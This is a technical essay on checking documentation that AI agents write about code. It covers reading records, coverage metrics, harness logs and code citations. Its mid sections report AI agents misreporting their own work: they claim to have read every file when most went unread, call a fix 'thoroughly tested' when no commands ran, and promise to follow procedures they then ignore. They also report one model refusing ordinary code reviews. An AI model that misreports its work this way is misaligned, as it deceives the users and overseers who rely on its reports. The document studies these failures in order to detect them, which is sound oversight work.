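The benchmark has substantial weaknesses. A single model grades the answers, and nobody has compared its grades with human ones. No person validated the gold answers either. An automatic comparison with the documentation found minor discrepancies in 61.6% of them, which stayed in the set, and passed the other 38.4%. Claude both wrote the gold answers and took the test, although DeepSeek's equal score suggests that this gave Claude little advantage in the code-only condition.

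All ten projects are in Python, and the code-only copies kept every name, so the mean of 0.857 reflects what models can do with well-named code. Zhang and colleagues leave replacing the names with meaningless ones to future work.

### Asking for the document without the repository

A reader can apply the no-repository condition to a single document:

1. Open a fresh session with the same model, and give it no repository, no web access and no notes from earlier sessions. With web access, it could simply fetch a public project's code.
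2. Give it the project's name, a one-line description and the headings of the document under review. Ask for the same document, and tell it to make its best guess where it doesn't know.
3. Repeat this two or three times, since a model's output varies from run to run.
4. Split the agent's document into claims and mark the ones that also appear in an unassisted version.

For the job runner, a model without the code would quite likely make the same false claims as the agent, so the sentence gives the reviewer no reason to believe the agent read anything. Suppose the agent had instead written that a job gets three attempts, with waits of 5 and 10 seconds between them, and goes into the dead-letter store 15 seconds after the last attempt fails. A model without the code would be very unlikely to produce that combination.

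A match between the agent's document and a guessed one doesn't prove that the agent skipped the code, because plenty of code follows convention and a careful reader would describe it the way a guesser would. Asking the agent what it read won't settle this, since its answer can be false. A claim that appears only in the agent's document may also be false, either because it is a different wrong guess or because it comes from an outdated docstring. The comparison is useful mainly for sorting claims before somebody checks them against the code.

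The comparison is most informative for private code, because the model has memorized little of it. For a project as well known as Django, an unassisted model will get much right, so the two documents will overlap heavily even if the agent read everything. With a closed service such as DeepWiki, the reviewer may have to substitute another strong model, and the texts may then differ because the models differ.

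Two variations help identify where a claim came from. If the unassisted model also receives a list of the file and function names, the names were enough to suggest any claims it newly gets right. If the agent documents a copy of the repository without comments and docstrings, as in the code-only condition, claims that disappear or change may have depended on the comments and docstrings. In the version of the retry example with the stale docstring, "exponential" might become "linear" in the second document, and the reviewer would know to look at the `return` line.

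## Recording which code the agent read

A reviewer needs a log of the run to see which files the agent read, because comparing the document with an unassisted version shows only which claims a model could have guessed. A *reading record* is a log of an agent's tool calls and their results, from which a program can work out which code entered the agent's context. *Coverage* is the share of the relevant files or lines that entered the context. Neither uses the agent's own account of what it read.

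### From tool results to coverage

A program can build the record from what the agent announces, what it requests or what the tools return. *ContextBench* stores the path and line range of each piece of code that an agent inspects, and for some agents it takes these from a note that the agent must write before each command. Relying on such notes is risky because the command that follows may not run. In one run, Devstral 2 wrote in a single reply that it was viewing the first 100 lines of a Django file, that it had found the problem and that the tests passed. The reply contained 107 commands, but the software accepts only one per reply, so it rejected the reply and ran none of them. The model then submitted its fix as "thoroughly tested".

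Smyth and colleagues use the results instead. Their set of tests, OverclaimBench, identifies what an agent read by matching text:

1. Collect every non-empty line of every file that the agent is supposed to cover.
2. Normalise each line by changing it to lower case, removing punctuation and symbols, and shrinking each run of spaces to one.
3. Keep a line only if something remains after normalising and the same text occurs in no other file in the workspace. These are the measurable lines. Leave a file out of the score if it has none.
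4. Search the tool results that the model received for the measurable lines. Count a file as touched as soon as one of its lines appears.
5. Divide the touched files by all scored files to get breadth, and the measurable lines that appeared by all measurable lines to get depth.

The third step is needed because a line such as `return None` could have come from almost any file. The program checks only results, so a shell command that prints forty files counts the same as forty separate reads, and a command that processes files without printing them doesn't count. In one run, GPT-5.6-terra compiled all 221 files of a payments service, but text from only 136 of them reached its context.

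The measure counts code as read even if it dropped out of the context before the agent wrote anything, which can happen in long runs. Normalising also deletes arithmetic signs, so `5 * (attempt + 1)` and `5 ** (attempt - 1)` become the same text. If two files differed only in that line, the program would discard it from both. Smyth and colleagues match more strictly for the faults they planted in the files. They remove spaces but keep the symbols, and each required line must appear whole in a single tool result.

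### A reading record for the retry example

Suppose the agent documenting the job runner lists the directory, opens `worker.py`, searches the repository for `MAX_ATTEMPTS` and never opens `retry.py`. The three files as printed earlier have ten lines of code, and no two are the same after normalising.

| File | Measurable lines | Lines in tool results | Touched |
|---|---|---|---|
| `config.py` | 1 | 1 | Yes |
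| `retry.py` | 2 | 0 | No |
| `worker.py` | 7 | 7 | Yes |

The agent read 80% of the lines, from two of the three files. `config.py` counts as one of the two because the search printed its only line, although the agent never opened the file. The directory listing doesn't count toward either figure because it shows only filenames.

Coverage is 80%, but the missing lines include the formula for the wait, so the record shows that "exponential backoff" is a guess. Checking the record doesn't catch the other three false claims (three retries, any kind of error, the last error raised), because the lines that contradict them were all in the agent's context.

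Suppose the agent also searches for `backoff`, and the search prints `def backoff(attempt):`. The agent has now read from all three files and seen nine of the ten lines, but not the formula. Total coverage can't reveal that gap, but a list of the lines needed to support each claim can. Smyth and colleagues prepared such lists for their planted faults before running any agent. A reviewer could do the same for the claim about waits by listing `sleep(backoff(attempt))` in `worker.py` and the `return` line in `retry.py`. A program could then check whether both lines appear in the tool results.

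The program should compare whole lines. For example, the line `try:` in `worker.py` normalises to "try", which also occurs in the filename `retry.py`. A substring search would find it in the directory listing and count `worker.py` as touched before the agent had opened it. In a larger repository, `try:` would occur in many files, so the third step would remove it. Search tools tend to print a filename and line number before each match, and the program has to strip these before comparing lines.

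### How often agents leave files unread

Smyth and colleagues asked twelve models to review sets of files in five scenarios. Eight of the models were proprietary and ran in their makers' own command-line tools. The other four were open-weight (anyone can download their parameters) and ran in Claude Code. Three scenarios involved code: a security audit of a billing service (100 files), a review of an infrastructure configuration (100 files) and a decision on whether to release a payments service (221 files). The other two involved 240 mathematical proofs and 519 documents from a software team's backlog.

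The agent had to write a one-page brief and say how it had scoped its review. The largest set of files took up 76% of the smallest context window among the proprietary models, so lack of space doesn't explain any files those models left unread. Each model did each scenario 20 times, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three code reviews, for a total of 1,140 runs.

In 774 runs (67.9%), the agent left at least one file untouched. A model judge, Claude Opus 4.8, compared the agent's final text with the list of untouched files. In 409 of these runs (52.8%) the agent falsely claimed to have read everything, in 213 (27.5%) it didn't mention the gap, and in 152 (19.6%) it admitted the gap. Smyth and colleagues call both the false claims and the omissions *misleading*. Together, these make up 80.4% of the incomplete runs.

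| Model | All files touched | Gap admitted | Gap not mentioned | Full reading falsely claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 13 | 14 | 48 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18 | 8 | 46 | 28 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (40 runs) | 0 | 6 | 12 | 22 |
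| GLM-5.3 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40 | 20 | 5 | 35 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33 | 10 | 15 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43 | 10 | 5 | 42 |

The figures are numbers of runs, out of 100 for every model except Gemini. Each model touched every file in fewer than half of its runs. The share of incomplete runs that were misleading ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna.

Some of the false claims were blatant. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 touched one proof out of 240 and reported that it had read all 240 in full. Claude Opus 5 wrote that it had read all 221 files of the payments service, "not a sample", when 46 had never entered its context. Reports could also mislead more subtly, by omission. In the run where it compiled the payments service, GPT-5.6-terra correctly reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", which a reader could easily take to mean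 that it had read them.

Some reports were honest, and the log could confirm them. In another run, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it had read 74 of the proofs line by line and that the main gap was a group of 113 it had not read. All 74 appear in the tool results.

The 67.9% figure is the share of reviews that missed at least one of the 519 files, so it doesn't show how much each review missed. In a separate experiment, six of the models worked without subagents (other agents to which an agent can hand parts of a task). They touched 86.9% of the files on average but missed at least one file in 57% of runs. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it.

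Smyth and colleagues also built their scenarios to elicit this behaviour. They developed them mainly by testing Claude Opus and chose large sets of files with nested directories because simpler ones didn't reliably produce overclaiming. They warn against generalising the rates to all agentic tasks, and five scenarios would be a small sample even if they hadn't been chosen to elicit overclaiming. The tasks were reviews rather than documentation, though describing a whole repository also requires reading many files.

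The verdicts on honesty come from a model judge. Smyth and colleagues had it judge each incomplete run eight times, and it gave the same verdict every time for 91.1% of the runs. This shows that the judge is consistent, but not that it is right. The counts of touched files don't involve the judge. Smyth and colleagues are withholding the scenarios from public release to keep future models from training on them, so other researchers will need their permission to repeat the study exactly.

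### Unread code and missed faults

The scenarios contained 15 planted faults in total, such as an endpoint that checks a user's permission for only the first account in a batch. Agents mentioned a fault 83.2% of the time when they had read all the evidence for it, and 1.8% of the time when they had read only some or none of it.

The results also differ according to what the agent said about its reading:

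| Type of run | Faults missed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All files touched | 342 of 1,055 | 32.4% |
| Gap not mentioned | 273 of 650 | 42.0% |
| Full reading falsely claimed | 720 of 1,237 | 58.2% |
| Gap admitted | 367 of 478 | 76.8% |

Agents that falsely claimed a full reading missed faults about 1.8 times as often as agents that touched every file. Agents that admitted to an incomplete reading missed faults even more often, so the false claim can't be the cause of the missed faults. They did worse partly because admissions were more common in the review of proofs, where the faults were hard to spot. When an agent admits to an incomplete reading, the user at least knows that faults may remain in the unread files.

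Even agents that opened every file failed to report nearly a third of the faults. Some had read only part of each file, and others had the faulty lines in their context but didn't mention them. When an agent writes documentation, any claim about lines that aren't in its reading record is a guess or comes from memory, and even a claim about lines it has read may be wrong.

Requiring delegation improved coverage. For six models, Smyth and colleagues compared 600 runs in which the agent had to use subagents with 600 in which it was not allowed to:

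| Measure | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Files touched, on average | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Lines read, on average | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted faults reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Runs with an untouched file | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading share of those runs | 80.7% | 93.8% |

The last row shows a decline in honesty among incomplete runs. But these runs became rarer, so the number of misleading reports fell from 276 to 183 out of 600.

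For documentation, the gain in coverage may not mean that the agent writing a page has read more code. The program counts a line as read if any subagent received it, but the writing agent may have received only the subagent's summary. Detail is lost in the same way when CodeWiki writes a parent page from child pages. A reading record for a document should therefore keep each agent's context separate and show which agent wrote each page.

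### Telling the agent to read each file

One remedy is to instruct the agent to open every file. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) tested whether six models follow such instructions. The models were given 50 files and a tool that could process all of them in one call. Shin counted a session as compliant if the log showed individual reads. The models, which included Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, are older than those in OverclaimBench.

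With the default wording, no model complied in any of 60 sessions. Claude Sonnet 4 promised to follow the procedure in all ten of its sessions but never did. Shin gives the default wording as "check these files", which doesn't by itself rule out a batch call, so the lack of compliance is weaker evidence of disobedience than it seems. An explicit order not to batch the reading raised compliance to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o-mini, 93% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 90% for Mistral Small and 10% for Llama 3.3, but GPT-4o stayed at 0%. Mentioning a deadline also raised compliance, to between 30% and 100%. A deadline gives no obvious reason to read more slowly, so it is difficult to say what in the wording caused the changes.

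Changing the task or the tools worked more reliably. When Shin removed the batch tool, compliance rose from 0% to 74.7% overall, though Llama reached only 24%. When the models had to report findings on each file before opening the next, five of the six complied in at least half of their sessions. A single message pointing out the lapse corrected it in all 30 sessions where Shin sent one.

A batch command that prints the files puts their text in the agent's context just as separate reads would, but one that returns only a summary or a verdict does not. A team commissioning documentation should therefore remove tools that summarise code, ask the agent for notes after each file, and send it a list of any files whose text is missing from its tool results. Shin's result for correction messages suggests that sending this list is effective and takes little effort, but it needs testing on current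 models.

Shin also asked nine people without specialist knowledge to judge from the text alone whether a session had followed the procedure. The majority recognised none of the 15 sessions that had. Shin concludes from a theorem in information theory that no reader, human or model, can detect from text that a session failed to follow the procedure. That overstates the theorem, which covers only the part of an agent's behaviour that can't be determined from its text. In a preliminary test, language models given the same texts averaged 40% to 53% on a three-way choice where random guessing would get 33%. So the text carries a little information, but scoring the log was right at least 95% of the time.

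### The case for selective reading

A good engineer asked to describe a job runner in a million-line repository would search for the entry point, follow the calls and stop when they had the answer. If agents do the same, low coverage may be a sign of skill, and requiring high coverage would waste time and fill the context with irrelevant code.

Smyth and colleagues anticipated this objection. They count a file as touched if a search prints one line of it, and they never count shallow reading of a touched file as overclaiming. They give an agent credit for saying that it read some files and searched the rest. They criticize agents that read selectively and report that they didn't.

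This is enough for a review where the user has assigned the files. In documentation the user usually names a subject, so coverage has to be measured as a share of the *relevant* code, and somebody has to decide what is relevant. For *ContextBench*, human experts identified the relevant code for 1,136 bug fixes and feature requests. They started from the known fix and traced the calls, inheritance and data connected to it, which took about 40 minutes per task. They then checked whether GPT-5 could repair the program within five attempts, given only the code they had marked.

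A document has no known fix to start from, but a parser can produce a rough substitute by listing everything a function calls or imports, directly or indirectly. For `run` in the retry example, that list includes `backoff` and `MAX_ATTEMPTS`. The list of lines needed for each claim is more precise, but somebody has to compile it.

*ContextBench* also supports measuring lines instead of files. The code that Claude Sonnet 4.5 declared essential to its fixes included 72.0% of the files that the experts had marked but only 58.8% of the marked lines. The figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro were 58.7% and 31.3%. The agents had seen more code than they declared, with a drop of between 18% and 44% (see the first section), so coverage is an upper limit on the code that an agent used.

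To measure how much of the code an agent has read, a program must count the distinct lines displayed, not the total amount of text. On average, 70.8% of what Claude Sonnet 4.5 retrieved at each step was code it had already retrieved.

Reading more code didn't always help. Of the four models tested with the same simple agent, GPT-5 declared the most marked lines (60.6%), but 70% of the lines it declared were unmarked, and it solved 47.2% of the tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declared slightly fewer marked lines and less irrelevant code, and solved 53.0%. A comparison of four models is suggestive at best, but it supports the view that agents shouldn't aim to read everything.

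Agents could still get considerably better at finding the right code. *Agent Retrieval Bench* (Qin and Xie, 2026) tests this skill separately from writing fixes, using 427 cases from 25 repositories. In a 45-case pilot, agents that started from files chosen by a search method explored less and ended with a better selection of files than agents that started from random irrelevant files. Agents that started from the correct files did better still.

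An agent's search can also miss relevant code. *ContextBench* describes an agent, OpenHands, working on a bug that made Django ignore time-zone settings. The agent searched for the name of a database function that only MySQL uses, so the results pointed to Django's MySQL code. A directory listing showed parallel directories for SQLite and Oracle, but the agent didn't open them. It reproduced the bug in SQLite but fixed only the MySQL code. A document based on the same search might have described the MySQL behaviour as true of Django in general. The reading record would have shown the problem, since a claim about all databases must be supported by lines from each database module.

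Claims with "only", "never" or "always" need different evidence. If a document states that `run` is the only function that puts jobs into the dead-letter store, the agent needs to have read `run` and also searched the whole repository for `dead_letter` and found no other use. Such a search may print very little, so it barely changes the coverage figure, but it is the main evidence for the claim. A reading record should therefore keep each search's pattern, the directories it covered and the results, even when there were none. A search for one name can still miss code that accesses the store under another name.

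So the objection holds against requiring an agent to read a minimum share of the whole repository. A skilled selective reader would still pass a check of whether the agent received the code needed for each claim, so the objection doesn't apply to that check.

### Who writes the record

The software that passes messages between a model and its tools, usually called the *harness*, also writes the log. The log is therefore independent of the model's account, but not of the harness or the company that supplies it.

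In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) audited sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that ran the agent. Three keep a log designed to be append-only, but that same software writes it. The other thirteen keep nothing of the kind. A language model judged each framework from its source code, and a second model from another company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen.

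A harness can *seal* its log with a digital signature or a hash chain, in which each entry includes a short fingerprint of the one before it. If somebody later changes an entry, the fingerprints no longer match. Sealing protects the log after the harness writes it but doesn't establish that the entries were true or complete when written. Dai and colleagues tested a hash chain on 28 records that were false from the start, and all of them passed verification.

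Gaps also arise without any bad intent. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sends several, the harness rejects the reply and logs neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, 19 of 28 runs in one of the study's sets had incomplete records. In total, Dai and colleagues compared 365 unaltered records with an outside log and found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all from SWE-agent.

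These gaps wouldn't change a coverage figure, because the refused calls presumably never ran and returned no code. It would be worse if a harness lost the result of a successful call, because the agent would appear not to have read a file that it had read.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) distinguishes *integrity*, meaning that nobody has changed the entries, from *completeness*, meaning that every event has an entry. A signature supports integrity. To test completeness, an auditor needs a second record that the harness didn't write, because a log can't reveal an event that the harness never recorded.

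Zhao and colleagues propose that a statement about an agent is auditable only if it specifies the policy, the actions and period covered, the records and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. "The agent read the code" specifies none of these. An auditable version would be "In this run, at this commit, at least one line unique to each file in `src` appeared in a tool result, according to the harness's log and a separately kept copy of the traffic with the model."

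An auditor can judge a statement about what the agent read to be *supported*, *contradicted* or *undecidable*. To show that the agent received `config.py`, the auditor needs only one authentic log entry containing its line. Showing that the agent never received `retry.py` is harder because the evidence is the absence of an entry, so the log must be complete. If the log may have gaps, the verdict on `retry.py` is undecidable.

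Dai and colleagues made a second record with a logger outside the harness. The logger stored the messages between the harness and the model, and the processes that the harness started. Comparing the two records exposed the gaps in SWE-agent's logs. In one set of runs, the model provider's copy of every call matched the outside log byte for byte. People and language models often miss altered records, but comparison with the outside log caught nearly all of them.

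An outside log that stores each request also records the model's context directly, because with most model interfaces the request contains the full text that the model will work from. The stored requests include files loaded at the start of a session, which logs of tool calls miss, and they show where the harness shortened a long result.

Whichever log a team uses, a program should do the counting, rather than a language model. Dai and colleagues asked three language models to examine records of runs and quote their evidence. In 74% to 91% of cases, the models correctly named the fault that the run had addressed, but they overestimated the share of their quotations that rested on something other than the agent's own words by 18 to 55 percentage points. A model asked whether an agent had read a file might similarly accept the agent's statement that it had.

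How much of this a team needs depends on whom it has reason to doubt. If it runs a well-known harness on its own machines, the main risk is a careless agent, and the ordinary log is probably good enough, provided the agent can't write to where the log is stored. If a supplier delivers the document and the log together, a signature on the log mainly shows that it hasn't changed since the supplier signed it. The customer could ask for the model provider's copy of the requests, or have the agent run behind a logger the customer controls.

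The law is unlikely to resolve this. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic logging, from December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others. But as Zhao and colleagues point out, it doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim, and many documentation tools probably won't count as high-risk. A customer who receives finished pages without a log can't compute coverage and has to check the claims against the code.

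## Requiring a code citation for every claim

A *code citation* links a claim to the commit, file and lines that support it. If a team requires one for every claim, a program can confirm in seconds that the cited locations exist, and a person can check a claim by reading a few lines instead of a few files.

### What a citation contains

A usable citation has four parts: the commit, the path of the file, a range of lines, and a short exact quotation from those lines. If line 1 of `worker.py` in the retry example is `def run(job):`, the citation for the claim that `run` stores a job after the last attempt could look like this:

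`jobrunner@4e1c9a2:worker.py:7 "dead_letter.put(job)"`

The quotation exposes wrong line numbers. If the agent miscounted, or took the number from another version of the file, the quotation won't match the text on line 7. *ReproAgent* (2026), a system that turns research papers into working code, stores nearly the same fields for each piece of reference code it reuses: repository, file path, matched line range and a preview of the snippet. A later repair step can then return to the snippet without searching for it again.

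A citation belongs beside the claim it supports. *AI-Research Agents in the Wild* (Komissarov and Ustyuzhanin, 2026) surveyed public repositories related to AI research agents. A coding agent wrote an "evidence card" about each repository, and the cards held 3,547 references, each giving a commit, a path and usually a line. Only 230 stood next to the statement they supported. The other 3,317 were in lists that covered a whole page, so a reader could not tell which source supported which statement.

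Cited line ranges should be short, because a citation to an entire file nearly always includes the evidence somewhere but makes the reader search for it. A claim that depends on code in several places needs several short citations.

### The checking procedure

1. Split the document into claims, and set aside headings and other text that asserts nothing.
2. Flag every claim that lacks a complete citation.
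3. Fetch each cited file at the cited commit, and reject the citation if the path doesn't exist there.
4. Check that the line range lies inside the file.
5. Compare the quotation with the cited lines, ignoring differences in spacing but keeping every symbol. If it doesn't match, search the rest of the file, which distinguishes a wrong line number from an invented quotation.
6. List the functions, classes and constants that the claim names, and check that each one exists at that commit.
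7. Check that the cited lines appear in the reading record.
8. Give a judge the claim and the cited lines, and ask whether the lines support the claim, contradict it or leave it undecided.

A person or a language model has to split the document into claims, since one sentence can hold several. The false sentence in the retry example holds four. A program can do almost all of the steps between splitting and judging support, although picking out the names in ordinary prose may take a language model. A person or a model then has to judge whether the cited code supports each claim, except for a few simple kinds of claim. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) uses a similar order for claims about an agent's run. The system rejects a claim with a missing or unsuitable reference before looking at what the claim says. It then retrieves the cited material, runs a mechanical check if the type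 of evidence allows one, and sends the remaining claims to a "faithfulness checker".

A claim about behaviour should also have to cite at least one executable line. Otherwise an agent could quote the outdated docstring from the earlier variant of `retry.py` as evidence of exponential backoff, and the false claim would pass every check. A parser can enforce this rule by distinguishing executable code from docstrings and comments.

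An agent can also run the quotation check before it writes. *Teaching AI to Verify Its Sources* (Gaigalas, 2026) describes an agent adding the JavaScript method `findLast` to a reference card. Gaigalas's tool found the phrase "iterates the array in reverse order" on the documentation page but not "returns the first matching element from the end of the array", so the agent dropped the second phrase. That phrase describes the method correctly, so the failed match showed only that the page doesn't use those exact words. Gaigalas checks web pages rather than code and gives no error rates. The method probably suits code better, because people copy code exactly more often than they paraphrase it.

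### How often citations lead to real code

Komissarov and Ustyuzhanin fetched all 3,547 references at their stated commits, with these results:

| Result | References |
|---|---|
| Leads to a source line | 3,306 |
| Names a file but no line | 132 |
| Names a line past the end of the file | 7 |
| Path not found at that commit | 102 |

Of the references, 93.2% led to a line. Of the 102 with a bad path, 27 were attempts to cite something the format can't express: 15 pointed to parts of commit messages, 6 to notebook cells and 6 to commit dates. A team that wants its documents to explain why the code is the way it is should allow citations to commit messages, since developers often record their reasons there.

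These references had no quotation, so one that was ten lines off would still have counted as leading to a source line. Finding a line also doesn't show that it is relevant to the claim. Komissarov and Ustyuzhanin therefore checked 538 of the classifications on their cards against facts taken directly from the repositories and papers. They found no contradictions in 176 checks across four categories, including how a system selects among candidates. But they found contradictions in 10 of 64 classifications for recurring design patterns and 10 of 59 for the cost of an iteration. The 93.2% doesn't reflect this error rate of about one in six.

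Arafat (2025) made citations a condition of answering questions about code. The paper describes 180 questions about 30 Python repositories, which Arafat put to six small open models such as DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B and Mistral-7B. For each question, a retrieval system selected pieces of code by matching keywords, by comparing meaning, and by following imports from one file to another. The model answered from those pieces and had to cite a file and a line range. A program then tested whether the cited range overlapped a retrieved piece of the same file. A cited range from line a to line b overlaps a retrieved piece from line c to line d if

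a ≤ d and c ≤ b

Arafat reports 92% "citation accuracy", compared with 78% for retrieval by meaning alone and 74% for keywords alone. The measure is the share of answers with at least one citation that passes the overlap test, so an answer with five claims needs only one valid citation. In 32% of the passing answers, the model supplied no valid citation, and the system appended the location of its top-ranked piece of code. Such a citation always overlaps because it comes from the retrieved code. These figures imply that the models supplied a valid citation themselves in about 63% of answers (0.92 × 0.68).

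The paper also claims "zero hallucinations", meaning that no invented location passes the check. This is useful because the overlap test would reject citations like those in a 30-question case study, where a 2023 version of ChatGPT without retrieval cited nonexistent files or wrong lines in 14 answers. But the program never compares an answer's claims with what the cited lines do, and Arafat acknowledges that it "cannot assess correctness". An answer saying that the job runner doubles its waits would pass and count towards the 92% if it cited both lines of `retry.py`.

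Checking only that a citation overlaps the retrieved lines is lenient, even as a check on locations. If a file has 664 lines and the system retrieved lines 600 to 664, a citation to lines 600 to 850 passes, although lines 665 to 850 don't exist. It is better to require that the agent's context contained the whole cited range.

The paper's exact figures deserve little weight because they are inconsistent. It gives the number of repositories as 30 in most places but six in the description of the experiment, and it reports no false alarms in one passage but one in 32 in another. Five developers also tried the system, and one said, "I trusted the explanation because I could immediately check the cited code." That comment is a slight reason to worry that citations may raise readers' confidence even when nobody checks them.

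One citation is often too few. Arafat found that 112 of the 180 questions needed code from more than one file. In 45 of these, the main function relied on a helper function defined elsewhere, and in 33 it relied on a setting defined elsewhere. The job runner relies on both a helper function, `backoff` in `retry.py`, and a setting, `MAX_ATTEMPTS` in `config.py`.

### Checking names and simple facts by rule

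DocAgent's evaluation is a good example of a check on the names in a document. Yang, Simoulin and colleagues (2025), in *DocAgent*, have a language model list the classes, functions, methods and attributes that a document mentions, leaving out Python's own and those of outside libraries. A program looks up each one in the repository's dependency graph, and the score is

existence ratio = |verified entities| / |extracted entities|

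Each name counts once, however often the document mentions it. The ratio catches invented functions, which are a problem in private code that the model wasn't trained on. Yang and colleagues call this measure "truthfulness", but it only checks that the names exist. The sentence "`run` waits exponentially longer, as calculated by `backoff`, and then raises the last error" scores 2 out of 2 because both functions exist. A vague page that mentions one real function also gets a perfect score. The hand-marked summaries in *ReFEree* showed that most mistakes aren't wrong names.

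Rules can go further for facts that a repository records in a standard place. *When CONTRIBUTING Files Fall Short* (Zheng, Zhou and Tan, 2026) presents ContribAlign, a system that revises open-source projects' guides for new contributors. Before a language model rewrites a guide, a rule-based verifier checks eight kinds of claim in the old guide and in other text retrieved from the repository: file paths, issue labels, package scripts, runtime versions, .NET target frameworks, platforms for automatic testing, governance files and licences. For an instruction to run a script, for example, the verifier looks for that script in the project's `package.json`.

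The verifier labels a passage *supported* if the repository confirms every claim it could check, *conflicting* if the repository clearly contradicts at least one, and *unverified* if it can't decide. ContribAlign removes only the conflicting passages. The verifier found 1,537 passages with something to check in 94 repositories, and the paper's first author checked 487 of them by hand:

| Verifier's label | Passages | Checked by hand | Label correct |
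|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 1,239 | 294 | 294 |
| Conflicting | 37 | 37 | 36 |
| Unverified | 261 | 156 | 50 |

Of the conflicts the verifier reported, 97.3% were real. The one false alarm concerned an issue label called `GFI Claimed!`, from which the program had dropped the exclamation mark. Zheng and colleagues estimate that the verifier found 91.5% of the conflicts, but this includes only the details it looked at in passages it had picked out as checkable. A false statement about what happens when a job fails would not be counted.

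Of the 156 unverified passages in the sample, 104 were correct and 2 contained conflicts that the verifier had missed. Deleting all unverified text would therefore remove mostly correct text. But keeping it lets some errors through. The revised guide for YamlDotNet, a .NET library, still listed outdated target frameworks because the verifier had left that passage undecided.

A team could write similar rules for its own documents. For the job runner, a program could compare any stated value of `MAX_ATTEMPTS` with the value in `config.py`. A general rule for checking claims about what happens after the last attempt would be hard to write, so a judge checks those.

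### Whether the cited lines support the claim

Suppose the agent attaches a citation to lines 1–7 of `worker.py`, with a correct quotation, to each claim in its false sentence about the job runner. The path resolves, the range fits and the quotation matches. If the agent opened the file, the lines are also in its reading record. A judge who gets only the cited lines can reach these verdicts:

| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
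|---|---|---|
| Any failed job is retried | Contradicted | The loop catches only `TransientError` |
| There are three retries | Undecided | The value of `MAX_ATTEMPTS` is in `config.py` |
| The backoff is exponential | Undecided | The formula is in `retry.py` |
| The last error is raised | Contradicted | `run` stores the job and returns |

The support check can therefore catch "raised", but it can only show that "exponential" lacks evidence, not that it is false. A careless judge might miss even that and accept the claim by assuming, as the agent did, that the backoff is exponential, because line 6 calls a function named `backoff` and exponential backoff is common.

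The judge's instructions should specify that a function's name is not evidence of what the function does. If a claim depends on a function that the cited lines merely call, the agent must also cite the line in that function that shows whether the claim is true. In this example, that is line 2 of `retry.py`, `return 5 * (attempt + 1)`, which contradicts the claim. Citing line 1, `def backoff(attempt):`, would pass the mechanical checks but add no evidence.

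When the judge answers "undecided", the claim should go back to the agent for a better citation. If the judge could answer only yes or no, a false claim and a true claim with a poor citation would both get a "no", and that answer wouldn't show whether the agent should correct the text or look for more evidence.

When a document has no citations, somebody first has to find the evidence. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) uses the log of the agent's run for this. A program records the agent's messages, commands, file reads and results. A language model then groups these records into steps and links the steps to the agent's claims, with labels such as "uses", "checked by" and "supports". A reviewer can start from a claim and follow the links back to the original records.

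In one of two case studies, an agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library for graphs, and reported that its tests passed. The linked records showed that the first test run had covered the main behaviour. The agent added handling for missing nodes only later, with a separate test. A reviewer could therefore see which test supported which part of the final claim.

A program creates the records in LEDGER, but a model adds the links, which may be wrong. Kim and colleagues don't measure how often the links are wrong, and they call the graph "an audit aid rather than a source of truth". For documentation, a "supports" link is best treated as a suggested citation that still has to pass the support check. The model adds the link after the agent has written the claim, so it also doesn't prove that the agent relied on the linked code.

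### Citation precision and recall

Two figures summarise how well the citations in a document do their job:

citation recall = claims that their citations fully support / all claims

citation precision = citations that help support their claim / all citations

Where a claim needs several citations together, each one that supplies a necessary part counts as helping. Here is a small page about the job runner:

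| Claim | Citations | Supported |
|---|---|---|
| A job gets at most three attempts | `worker.py:2-4`, `config.py:1` | Yes |
| Each wait is five seconds longer than the last | `worker.py:2-6`, `retry.py:2` | Yes |
| A job that uses up its attempts goes into the dead-letter store | `worker.py:2-7` | Yes |
| An error other than `TransientError` goes to the caller of `run` | `worker.py:1` | No |
| No other code writes to the dead-letter store | None | No |

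The citations support three of the five claims, so recall is 3/5 = 0.60. Five of the six citations help, so precision is 5/6 = 0.83.

All five claims are true of the three files. This page would ideally score 1.0 on the truthfulness measure that Bae and colleagues use, because their judge looks for evidence in the code whether or not the document cites it. When citation recall is low, a reader can't confirm all the claims from the citations, but the claims may still be true. High recall doesn't guarantee truth either, because a citation may point to outdated code or a misleading comment.

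An agent could raise precision and recall without improving the document much. If it deletes the useless citation to line 1 of `worker.py`, precision rises to 1.0. If it instead widens that citation to the whole file, recall rises to 0.80 and precision to 1.0, because the file includes the `except` line that the claim depends on. A team that sets targets for precision and recall should also limit the number of lines in a citation.

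Both figures depend on the model judge's verdicts, which can be wrong, so a person should check a sample of them, especially those marked "supported".

### Claims of absence

The last claim in the table, that no other code writes to the dead-letter store, is based on a search, so its citation must state that search. Claims such as "nothing else writes to this table" or "the service never deletes a user's files" need the same kind of citation, and engineers rely on them when they change code.

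Komissarov and Ustyuzhanin required this whenever a card stated that a system lacked something, such as a language model acting as judge. The evidence had to give the commit, the paths and patterns searched, and the empty result. If it didn't, they recorded the claim as "not demonstrated", even if nothing spoke against it. For the job runner, a citation could read:

`jobrunner@4e1c9a2: search all files for "dead_letter"; only use: worker.py:7`

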